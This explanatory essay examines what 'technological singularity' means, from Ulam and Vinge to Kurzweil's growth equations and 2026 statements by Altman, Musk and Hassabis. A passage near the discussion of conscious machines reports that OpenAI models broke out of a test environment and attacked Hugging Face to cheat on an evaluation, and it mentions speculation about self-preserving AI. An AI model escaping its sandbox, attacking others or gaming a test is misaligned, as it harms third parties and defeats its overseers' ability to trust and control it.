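# The technological singularity: what the word claims and what it does not

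## Where the word came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), would change human life so quickly or deeply that the world afterwards would little resemble the world before. Writers on the subject agree on little more than that. Some use the word for the acceleration of technological change in general. Others mean the moment when minds smarter than human ones make the future impossible to foresee, or a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings from the literature, including the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the reverse of the popular idea.

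Histories of the term usually begin with a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

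Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, without giving its date or saying which of the two men used the word. Later writers, such as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, have credited the term to von Neumann. They may be right, but Ulam's sentence does not settle it. His exact wording may not be reliable either. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the memoir as "written in haste", though there was still time to correct it.

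"Essential" is a technical term from the theory of complex functions, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that no value assigned there would make it well behaved. A page later, Ulam used another term from the same theory, writing that von Neumann forecast political events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, but it cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two terms, and may not have intended a connection. According to the memoir, von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly right, but his fear of another calamity almost immediately after it was wrong.

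Ulam's sentence combines the idea that progress keeps getting faster with the idea that it leads to a point past which human affairs cannot go on as before. Neither idea implies the other. A quantity that doubles every ten years accelerates forever without reaching any special point. A break can also come without acceleration, as in a case Sandberg describes where human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. For a long time the machines are so far below people that hardly anyone notices their progress. Then they cross the fairly narrow human range and keep going.

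The statistician I. J. Good discussed intelligent machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention, in talks in 1962 and 1963. He worked the talks into a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* (2010) that few of Good's contemporaries took much notice.

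Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the word the name of an event. He used it in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave a fuller account ten years later in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. There he applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and described four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030.

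Vinge's 1993 essay quotes both Ulam and Good, and Vinge saw that they differed. He thought von Neumann had "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Even so, the essay opens with the acceleration of technology, goes on to Good's idea of a runaway increase in intelligence, and then reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". All three main modern meanings appear within a few paragraphs, as Sandberg also notes, which makes the later confusion easier to understand.

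The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technologies improve along exponential curves regular enough to use for forecasting, and he put the singularity in 2045. Burden and colleagues contrast that date with the lack of any formal framework behind such claims at the time.

### Two borrowed images

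In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no sensible value, often because it becomes infinite. For example, 1/x equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is zero. Physicists meet the same difficulty at the centre of a black hole, where their equations imply that the whole mass occupies an infinitesimal volume. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains the technological sense as an extension of this one, in which technology accelerates "off the map".

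The other image also comes from the black hole, but from its event horizon, a surface around the centre. No light can escape from inside this surface, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. No quantity has to become infinite at the horizon. Vinge explained, in a remark reproduced in an Elon University profile, that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His explanation therefore describes the event horizon, although "singularity" is the name for the centre.

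The two images support different claims. An infinity describes how fast something grows, and someone who knew the law of growth could calculate exactly when it would come. A horizon limits what observers can know and could exist even if growth were slow. Chalmers keeps a "very strict sense" of the word for the case where speed and intelligence go to infinity. The laws of physics probably rule that case out, as Chalmers says, but they may still allow speed and intelligence far beyond the human level.

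### When growth reaches infinity

One equation is enough to separate growth that merely continues from growth that runs to infinity:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is the level of technology or knowledge, t is time in years, and g sets the basic pace. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly existing technology speeds up the development of more.

If φ = 1, growth is proportional to what is already there, which is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is below 1, X keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises as X rises. Starting from a level X₀, integration then gives

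1/X^(φ−1) = 1/X₀^(φ−1) − g(φ−1)t

The right-hand side shrinks steadily as time passes. The left-hand side can reach zero only if X is infinite, and this happens at

t = 1/(g(φ−1)X₀^(φ−1))

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity: the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date.

With g = 0.02 a year and X₀ = 1, growth starts at 2 per cent a year whatever the value of φ. The table shows X for three values of the exponent.

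| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With φ = 1, X doubles every 35 years forever. With φ = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 29 years, and the next three take about 21, 15 and 10. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

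After ten years the columns are still within about 2 per cent of one another, so a short run of data, particularly noisy data, gives almost no evidence about whether φ is above 1. The date at which X becomes infinite is also very sensitive to φ. With the same g and X₀, it is 500 years away if φ = 1.1 and 50 years away if φ = 2.

Growth can be faster than exponential and still stay finite at every date. Sandberg gives the example dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, which is ordinary exponential growth multiplied by 1 + log X. The result is a double exponential, which grows very fast but has no singularity. If the logarithm is squared, however, X becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's exponential curves, taken as they stand, contain no mathematical singularity.

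Real quantities do not become infinite, and the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen thought this ruled out any model in which φ is above 1, because knowledge would become infinite in finite time. They also required that knowledge not start from zero at a definite date in the past, which rules out φ below 1 and leaves only exponential growth.

Sandberg objects that this requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time, which no one has to believe. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain infinities, and physicists treat these as signs of where the theories stop applying, not as reasons to discard them. Similarly, a factor that the modeller left out of a growth model will take over before the date when growth would become infinite. Whether to believe the model until then depends on how well it fits the past and present.

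Human population is a real case. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity in late 2026. In its simplest form the curve is N = C/(T − t), where N is population, T is the date when N becomes infinite and C is a constant. This is the growth equation with φ = 2. The paper named Friday, November 13, 2026 as doomsday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

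On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. From about 3 billion in 1960, it should have reached 6 billion around 1993, 12 billion around 2010 and 24 billion around 2018. When the day arrived last month, the true figure was a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula had stayed fairly accurate until about 1993; Sandberg puts the departure earlier, at about 1970. The curve failed decades before the date when it would reach infinity because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for. The formula gave decent forecasts for at least a decade after 1960, even though populations cannot be infinite, but it was badly wrong about the next half-century despite having fitted two millennia of data.

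### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, tried to separate the word's meanings in a 2007 essay for the institute's blog. The essay describes three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the event horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will bring a future different in kind from anything before, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The core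 claim of the intelligence explosion school is that minds able to improve on human intelligence start a feedback loop, because they can use each gain to make further gains. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process surges to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent humans) before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the event horizon school's strong claim that such a future is unpredictable, and it assumes far slower change than the intelligence explosion school's strong claim implies.

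## What people mean by "singularity" in public today

The heads of several AI companies now say the singularity is near or has already begun. They rarely say which of Yudkowsky's three ideas they mean, and their exact words often support a weaker claim than the one in the headlines.

### Altman: past the horizon, inside, and on the eve

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). "Takeoff" is a common term for the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which Altman thought humanity was close to building. He seems to use "event horizon" to mean a point of no return, not a limit on foresight, because he went on to make forecasts. He expected systems that could find new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots able to do tasks in the real world in 2027. For the 2030s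 he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant", but he found the discoveries of 2035 hard even to imagine.

Much of the essay is about acceleration. Altman described technological progress as "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Every exponential looks this way. If an ability doubles every year, then in any year it is about a thousand times greater than it was ten years earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten years later. Altman accepted that such a curve has no special point when he wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

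He also described three feedback loops. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, the money that AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots and the factories that supply them. He called the first loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but acknowledged that it differed from an AI system updating its own code with no human help. He wrote that the rate of progress would be quite different if AI allowed a decade of research in a year or a month.

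Thirteen months later Altman sounded more definite. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he called it the moment that he and others used to discuss at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quoted another line from the interview, "This is the moment." Altman gave no test in these remarks for whether the moment has come. The closest to one is his estimate, reported by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), that AI could already automate 30 to 40 per cent of the work people do. That would be an enormous economic change, but AI could do that much work without being smarter than people overall or improving itself.

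On 6 December 2026, Altman said on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast that "the SF crowd", presumably San Francisco's, was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the remark and his call for shared limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

If all three statements are about one event, the last two contradict each other, because something that had begun by July could not still be about to begin in December. The 2025 essay is consistent with the December remark, since anyone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. Altman may have changed his mind between July and December, but more probably he uses the word loosely, for a period without a sharp beginning.

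### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and runs the carmaker Tesla, posted on 22 November 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and added, "Welcome to the Singularity" (Mark 2026, *Elon Musk*). Of the recent statements, this is the closest to Vinge's usage, in which the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. It is also bolder than what Musk wrote on 31 July, that AI already surpassed humans in many ways and that we were in the singularity (凤凰网). Surpassing humans in many ways is a low standard, since pocket calculators and chess programs surpassed them in their own fields long ago.

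Musk also used the phrase about cars. In *Welcome to the Singularity*, srmanuel (2026), a user of the American forum Free Republic, paraphrased a second post from November, in which Musk gave the same welcome, citing a 25-fold safety improvement in version 15 of Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving. Tesla's figure concerns how well the software handles safety-critical situations. As 凤凰网 (2026) pointed out in *特斯拉FSD V15开始推送，马斯克：驾驶能力已超越人类*, it does not mean 25 times fewer accidents, and a driver must still supervise the car.

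The figure also compares the new software with older software, not with people. Suppose, for illustration, that the old version made a serious error every 1,000 miles and a human driver made one every 100,000. A 25-fold improvement would bring the car to 25,000 miles, still four times worse than the human. If the old version were good enough, the same improvement would put the car well ahead. Musk says version 15 deserves the name "super intelligence" because it drives better than humans. But driving is one skill. A car that drove better than everyone would save many lives, but it would not design a better car or make the next decade harder to predict.

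Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, used a gentler image at the end of Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026. Semafor quotes him as saying: "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Tokenfeed gives a longer sentence, in which he expected people to look back and realise that they "were standing in the foothills". This version is weaker because it leaves the judgement to later observers. Hassabis repeated it at Stanford, where he thought people would see it "ten years from now" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

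The word "foothills" suggests that the singularity is still a long way off, yet Hassabis told Semafor that by his interpretation it "means the era that we're in". His other claims are more concrete. He told Semafor that AI agents were starting to work and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds his forecast that artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means roughly human-level AI, could arrive within four years. At Stanford he suggested that its impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster. Together, these figures imply a hundredfold increase in the rate of change, which is very large but finite, and Hassabis did not say that the result would be impossible to foresee.

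Hassabis's "foothills" image changed again in translation. 凤凰网 reported that he had called AI a 雏形, or embryonic form, of the singularity. That wording makes AI an early stage of the singularity itself, whereas "foothills" suggests a place on the way to it.

### Definitions in the news and on Wikipedia

Most of the reporters added their own definitions. ABC News described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that may be hard to control fully. In the *Newsweek* article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) described a turning point at which AI advances so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Stanciuc defined it as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. 凤凰网 defined it as AI improving itself faster than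 people can monitor and control it.

| Source | AI smarter than people | AI improves itself | Very fast change | Beyond understanding | Beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | | yes | yes | | possibly |
| Sanders | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Stanciuc | | | yes | yes | |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | yes | | | | |
| 凤凰网 | | yes | yes | | yes |

No column in the table is full. A technology could also meet the definition from ABC News or *Newsweek* without meeting the other. If AI systems improved themselves slowly, while scientists checked and understood each step, the technology would meet ABC's threshold of self-improvement but remain within human control and comprehension. If human engineers built increasingly strange systems too quickly for anyone to keep up, *Newsweek*'s condition would be met without any self-improvement.

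The choice affects what readers think Altman claimed. The definition in the ABC report is the reporter's, and Altman does not mention self-improvement in the remarks it quotes. A reader could easily conclude that Altman had announced in July that AI now improves itself. In December he described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people had yet to press.

Reporters also disagree about what Kurzweil meant. 凤凰网 credits him with the definition about self-improvement outrunning human control, which is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Kurzweil's version involves an unmistakable break, after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Kurzweil did write of a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but he is best known for his dated predictions of technological progress.

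Wikipedia's opening definition has also changed. An older version of the article *Technological singularity*, from 2017 or later, defined the singularity as the hypothesis that the invention of artificial superintelligence would "abruptly trigger runaway technological growth" and change civilisation unfathomably. A later version, which editors updated after ChatGPT appeared, defines it as a future point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, with unforeseeable consequences. The opening sentence no longer includes superintelligence or the word "abruptly". The older article presented the self-improving machine as the content of the hypothesis, while the later one presents it as the most popular version.

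The newer definition covers more cases, such as runaway growth in nanotechnology without intelligent machines. It also puts more weight on control, as several of the news definitions do. Two snapshots cannot show when or why the wording changed. They record the definitions Wikipedia's editors settled on, which may differ from what most people understand by the term.

No pollster seems to have asked the public what "singularity" means. The closest survey was of experts, and it did not use the word. In 2017 researchers emailed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Because the question named one argument, respondents were at least judging the same thing. According to the older *Technological singularity*, 29 per cent thought the argument was likely or quite likely to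 be correct, 21 per cent thought the chances were about even, and 50 per cent thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

The Free Republic thread about Musk's posts gives an informal view of how other people understand the word. The user srmanuel asked whether AI had surpassed human intelligence and was now improving itself. Within 23 minutes, the replies included a comparison of the singularity to a black hole that absorbs everything near it, a definition of it as AI taking over everything, and a line from the Book of Revelation about the number of the beast. These few forum users are not a representative sample of the public, but they clearly did not share one idea of what the word means.

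### What else the word brings with it

People often take the word to imply several further claims, most commonly a date. Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, and srmanuel proposed 22 November 2026 as "SINGULARITY DAY". But Sanders notes that the singularity has no set date and no agreed, measurable threshold.

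People often bring up Moore's law next, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Altman compared it with the cost of using AI. He put Moore's law at a doubling every 18 months and wrote that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate the cost halves about every 3.6 months, five times as often as Moore's law doubles in his version. He also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, multiplying the resources by ten every year raises intelligence by the same amount each year. Altman argued that the economic value of such a linear rise is "super-exponential". For Altman, then, cost, intelligence and value follow three different curves, so comparing one of them with Moore's law shows little about the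 others.

Moore's law also leads to the idea of infinite progress. The older *Technological singularity* applies the pattern of a finite-time singularity to computers. If the first doubling of speed takes 18 months and the designers then run on the faster machines, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, so speed would become infinite after three years. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher quoted in the article, replied that there is a limit to how big and fast computers can be, so we would "end up in the same place" a little sooner.

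The older Wikipedia definition also implies suddenness, since it uses the word "abruptly". Musk's "has arrived" suggests some suddenness too, but Altman's "bit by bit" and Hassabis's image of foothills suggest gradual change. Gradual change is the main theme of Altman's essay, so people who object to the singularity because technology changes gradually are not disagreeing with him on that point.

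Conscious machines appear less often in current statements about the singularity than in films. Vinge's 1993 phrase about networks that "wake up" implies them fairly directly. A weaker idea, that AI would act independently, came up in July after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them. He said AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Sanders similarly mentions speculation that a self-improving AI would develop a need for self-preservation. A system could do all this without feeling anything, so neither statement strictly requires consciousness, though readers may well assume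 it.

The ideas of immortality and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, come mainly from Kurzweil. The older *Technological singularity* quotes his promise that the singularity will let us "transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains", the most obvious of which is death. Altman's essay describes a milder version in which "the merge happens slowly". He expected some people to "plug in" through links between brains and computers, and many others to live much as before.

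Hopes of abundance are easier to document. In a June 2025 essay, Altman promised "Intelligence too cheap to meter". Sanders reports that in December Altman told his hosts that AI would push prices down so far that GDP might fall while people's quality of life rose a lot, and that the common cold would become a thing of the past. Sanders's own definition of the singularity, which accompanied Altman's remark in *Newsweek*, includes loss of control. Altman clearly does not define it that way. He expects the singularity but wants people to stay in control throughout, and he sees loss of control as a danger that good policy might avoid.

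### Altman's December statement taken apart

In his December interview, Altman combines claims about speed, predictability and self-improvement. On speed, he says that AI already makes discoveries at an "incredible rate" and that the next generation of models, given enough computing power, will invent things that were impossible to invent before. His examples, in Stanciuc's report, range from video games and new chips to space elevators and nanobots.

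The claim about predictability is that people lack a strong intuition about what models much smarter than themselves could do, or how quickly. Altman qualified this by saying that the order of the inventions would probably be very unpredictable, but "the trend seems certain at this point". Such qualifications are easily lost. The introduction to a Chinese transcript of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), attributes to Altman the view that history is no longer a reliable guide. In the transcript itself, one of the hosts says this, and Altman replies that OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress to help people predict what comes next.

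Altman said he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and have nothing go wrong. His explicit claim was about risk, but it assumes that AI systems could, now or soon, take over the work of building better AI systems, and that assumption is the factual claim to test.

Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose first that only the claim about speed is true. Human researchers design every new model, companies buy more computing power each year, and the models make ten times as many discoveries each year as the year before. The growth is regular enough that forecasters correctly predict which kinds of problem the models will solve next year and how many.

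Suppose a model much smarter than any person exists, and governments forbid anyone, including the model, to improve it. Its inventions arrive no faster than human ones did in the twentieth century, because engineers need years to build and test each one. Still, nobody can guess whether the next will be a medicine or an engine, or what it will make possible. In this case only the claim about predictability is true. Altman takes part of this case seriously, saying in the 凤凰网 transcript that he has no strong sense of how much slower progress will be where AI must wait for data from the physical world.

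Finally, suppose that AI systems do all AI research without human help, but that each improvement is harder to make than the last. On some scale of ability, today's systems score 100. The next generation gains 10 points, the one after it 5, then 2.5, with a year between generations. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120. AI is improving itself, yet progress is slow and next year's score is easy to calculate.

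The three may well occur together. Successful self-improvement could speed up discovery and widen the gap between models and people, and a wider gap would make the models harder to predict. But evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. Altman remarked that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen at the start of 2026 what models would do in mathematics by the end of the year. This is good evidence that people find it hard to predict what models will do, but it is not evidence about whether AI can run its own development, because experts could have been just as surprised by models that people had designed.

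The difference also affects which limits would help. According to Stanciuc, Altman has suggested limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, and limiting how fast and how far self-improvement may go. A limit on self-improvement would do nothing about the unpredictable model that governments had already frozen, since nobody is improving it. A limit on how much smarter than people AI may become would address that case, provided governments imposed it before anyone built the model.

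## The claim that technology accelerates along predictable curves

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology feeds on itself, so the next few decades should bring more change than the last few did. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky observed that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. This is hardly controversial. The school's strong claim, that change follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision, is much harder to defend and does not follow from the core claim. A rumour also feeds on itself, since everyone who hears it can pass it on, but nobody can calculate from that when it will reach a particular person.

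### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) gave the best-known defence of the strong claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. The essay's abstract, reproduced in Gurteen (2002), *The Law of Accelerating Returns by Ray Kurzweil*, forecasts about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the 2001 rate. A rate of progress that doubles every decade gives roughly this figure. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the ten decades are worth 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, a total of 20,460. Counting the growth continuously gives about 14,800.

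Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. By Bess's account, the whole 20th century amounts to 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, the process doubles again in 14 years, then in 7, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit into 28 years. But a rate that doubles every decade produces each successive 20 years' worth of progress in about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of these intervals grows without limit, so there is no final date. Bess's objection that no exponential growth can last forever is stronger.

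Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers evolution, in which he includes technology as well as life. In the version Sandberg quotes, evolution uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate also increases. A method such as shrinking transistors gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, and then a different method takes over.

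Business Insider quotes a narrower version, in which only "fundamental measures of information technology" follow predictable exponential paths. This version is easier to test because calculations per dollar are measurable, but it does not predict what people will be able to do with those calculations.

### How the model works

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V the speed of computation that a given sum of money buys. Better knowledge makes computers faster, in simple proportion:

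V = c₁W

Faster computers in turn help people add to their knowledge:

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil considered this conservative, because independent improvements multiply. If a computer's circuits run twice as fast and its algorithm needs half as many steps, it finishes the task four times as fast.

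His data also seemed to show something steeper. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. To explain this he added the resources that people devote to computation, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Integration gives

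W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another, so it stays finite at every date.

In these equations N depends only on time. Sandberg finds it unclear why the resources should grow at a steady rate set outside the model, when the economy that supplies them presumably benefits from new knowledge. Kurzweil's own writing supports the objection. He wrote that the growing power of technology "results in exponential growth of the economy", and his law describes money going to whatever technology has made more effective, but his equation includes neither effect.

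If N is instead proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ W². This is the growth equation with φ = 2, so knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year in every column.

| Years | Fixed resources | Resources grow 2% a year from outside | Resources grow in step with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
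| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | – |

The last two columns differ by less than 5 per cent after 25 years, but after 50 years one is infinite while the other is still below 6.

Sandberg slightly overstates the case when he writes that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have essentially this effect. If resources rise only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result is still a double exponential, and Kurzweil used such a term in another derivation. He argued that a network of n users is worth about n log n, because doubling the size of the internet makes it somewhat more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed n². Metcalfe's formula, used in the same way, would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's smooth curve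 therefore requires the feedback to be absent or very weak.

Kurzweil rejected a curve that reaches infinity in favor of a double exponential, because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy. But a double exponential also passes any finite limit eventually, so the limit rules out both curves in the long run and doesn't help us choose between them for the next 30 years. His better argument is that the double exponential fits the data, and that argument depends on how good the data are.

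### Population and output

For technology in general, the longest records are indirect. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which technology comes from people having ideas, so that population can serve as a measure of technological growth. In Sandberg's presentation, total output Y depends on technology A and population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1. Population rises until output per person is back at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people, not richer ones. More people and better existing technology both speed up invention:

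dA/dt = BLA

Because output per person is fixed, L is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Combining the two relations gives

dL/dt = B((1−α)/α)L²

The growth rate of population should therefore be proportional to population itself, and Kremer found that for most of history it roughly was. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Those with more people later developed more advanced technology. This comparison is probably the best evidence for the core claim, because it tests the proposed cause and not only the shape of a curve.

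But Kremer's equation also shows how a well-supported curve can fail. It produces the same hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted to 24 historical population estimates. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on this curve, the world's population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

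The curve failed around 1970 or, as Shendruk thinks, only in the 1990s. The date may depend on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total population. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, whereas the curve had it rising from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. The total took longer to diverge. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, the curve gives 5.4 billion for 1990, very close to the true figure of about 5.3 billion. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast still held, two decades after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

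Von Foerster may not have been surprised. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that the 1960 paper suggested social or biological limits would act as a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population. Better technology no longer leads to more people as it does in Kremer's model, but larger or better-educated populations may still invent more. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg describes, thinks parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, so technology can continue to accelerate even if population growth does not.

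The economist Robin Hanson drew a different conclusion from estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three exponential growth modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data well, and better than a hyperbola did. Their doubling times were about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth was roughly constant within each mode, and the economy moved to the next mode in less than one doubling time of the old one. Sandberg notes that this contradicts the claim that growth has been accelerating recently. On Hanson's account, growth speeds up in rare jumps, so extending the farming-era curve would not have predicted industrial growth.

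Hanson suggested that another jump in the growth rate might come this century. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, but this extrapolates from only two jumps. Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry also implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year, whereas world output has usually grown by 3 to 5 per cent a year since 1950. In Hanson's fit, industry complements farming instead of simply replacing it, so growth approaches the full industrial rate gradually and has not reached it yet.

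William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of an approaching jump in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He argued that whether one happens depends on how easily information can replace other goods. Suppose the price of information goods falls by 10 per cent a year relative to other prices. If people respond by buying 15 per cent more of them relative to other goods, their share of spending rises, and the fastest-improving sector eventually makes up most of the economy. If people buy only 5 per cent more, the share shrinks, and sectors that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing care, hold back overall growth. Similarly, cheap capital must be able to replace labour in production.

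Nordhaus checked whether the relevant shares were rising in American data and whether productivity growth was accelerating. He found a few signs of an approaching economic singularity, including a slow rise in capital's share of income, but most were absent, and he concluded that one was not near. His data predate the recent boom in AI, so they are of little use for judging whether one has come nearer since.

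An economist writing for Econlib (2005) proposed a simpler check, which was whether output per person would grow more than fivefold by 2025. Growth that fast, 8.4 per cent a year, would have made American worries about debt, pensions and health care trivial. Output per person in the United States rose by only about 30 per cent over the 20 years. Computing became far cheaper in that time, so exponential progress in information technology can evidently continue for two decades without the wider economy accelerating.

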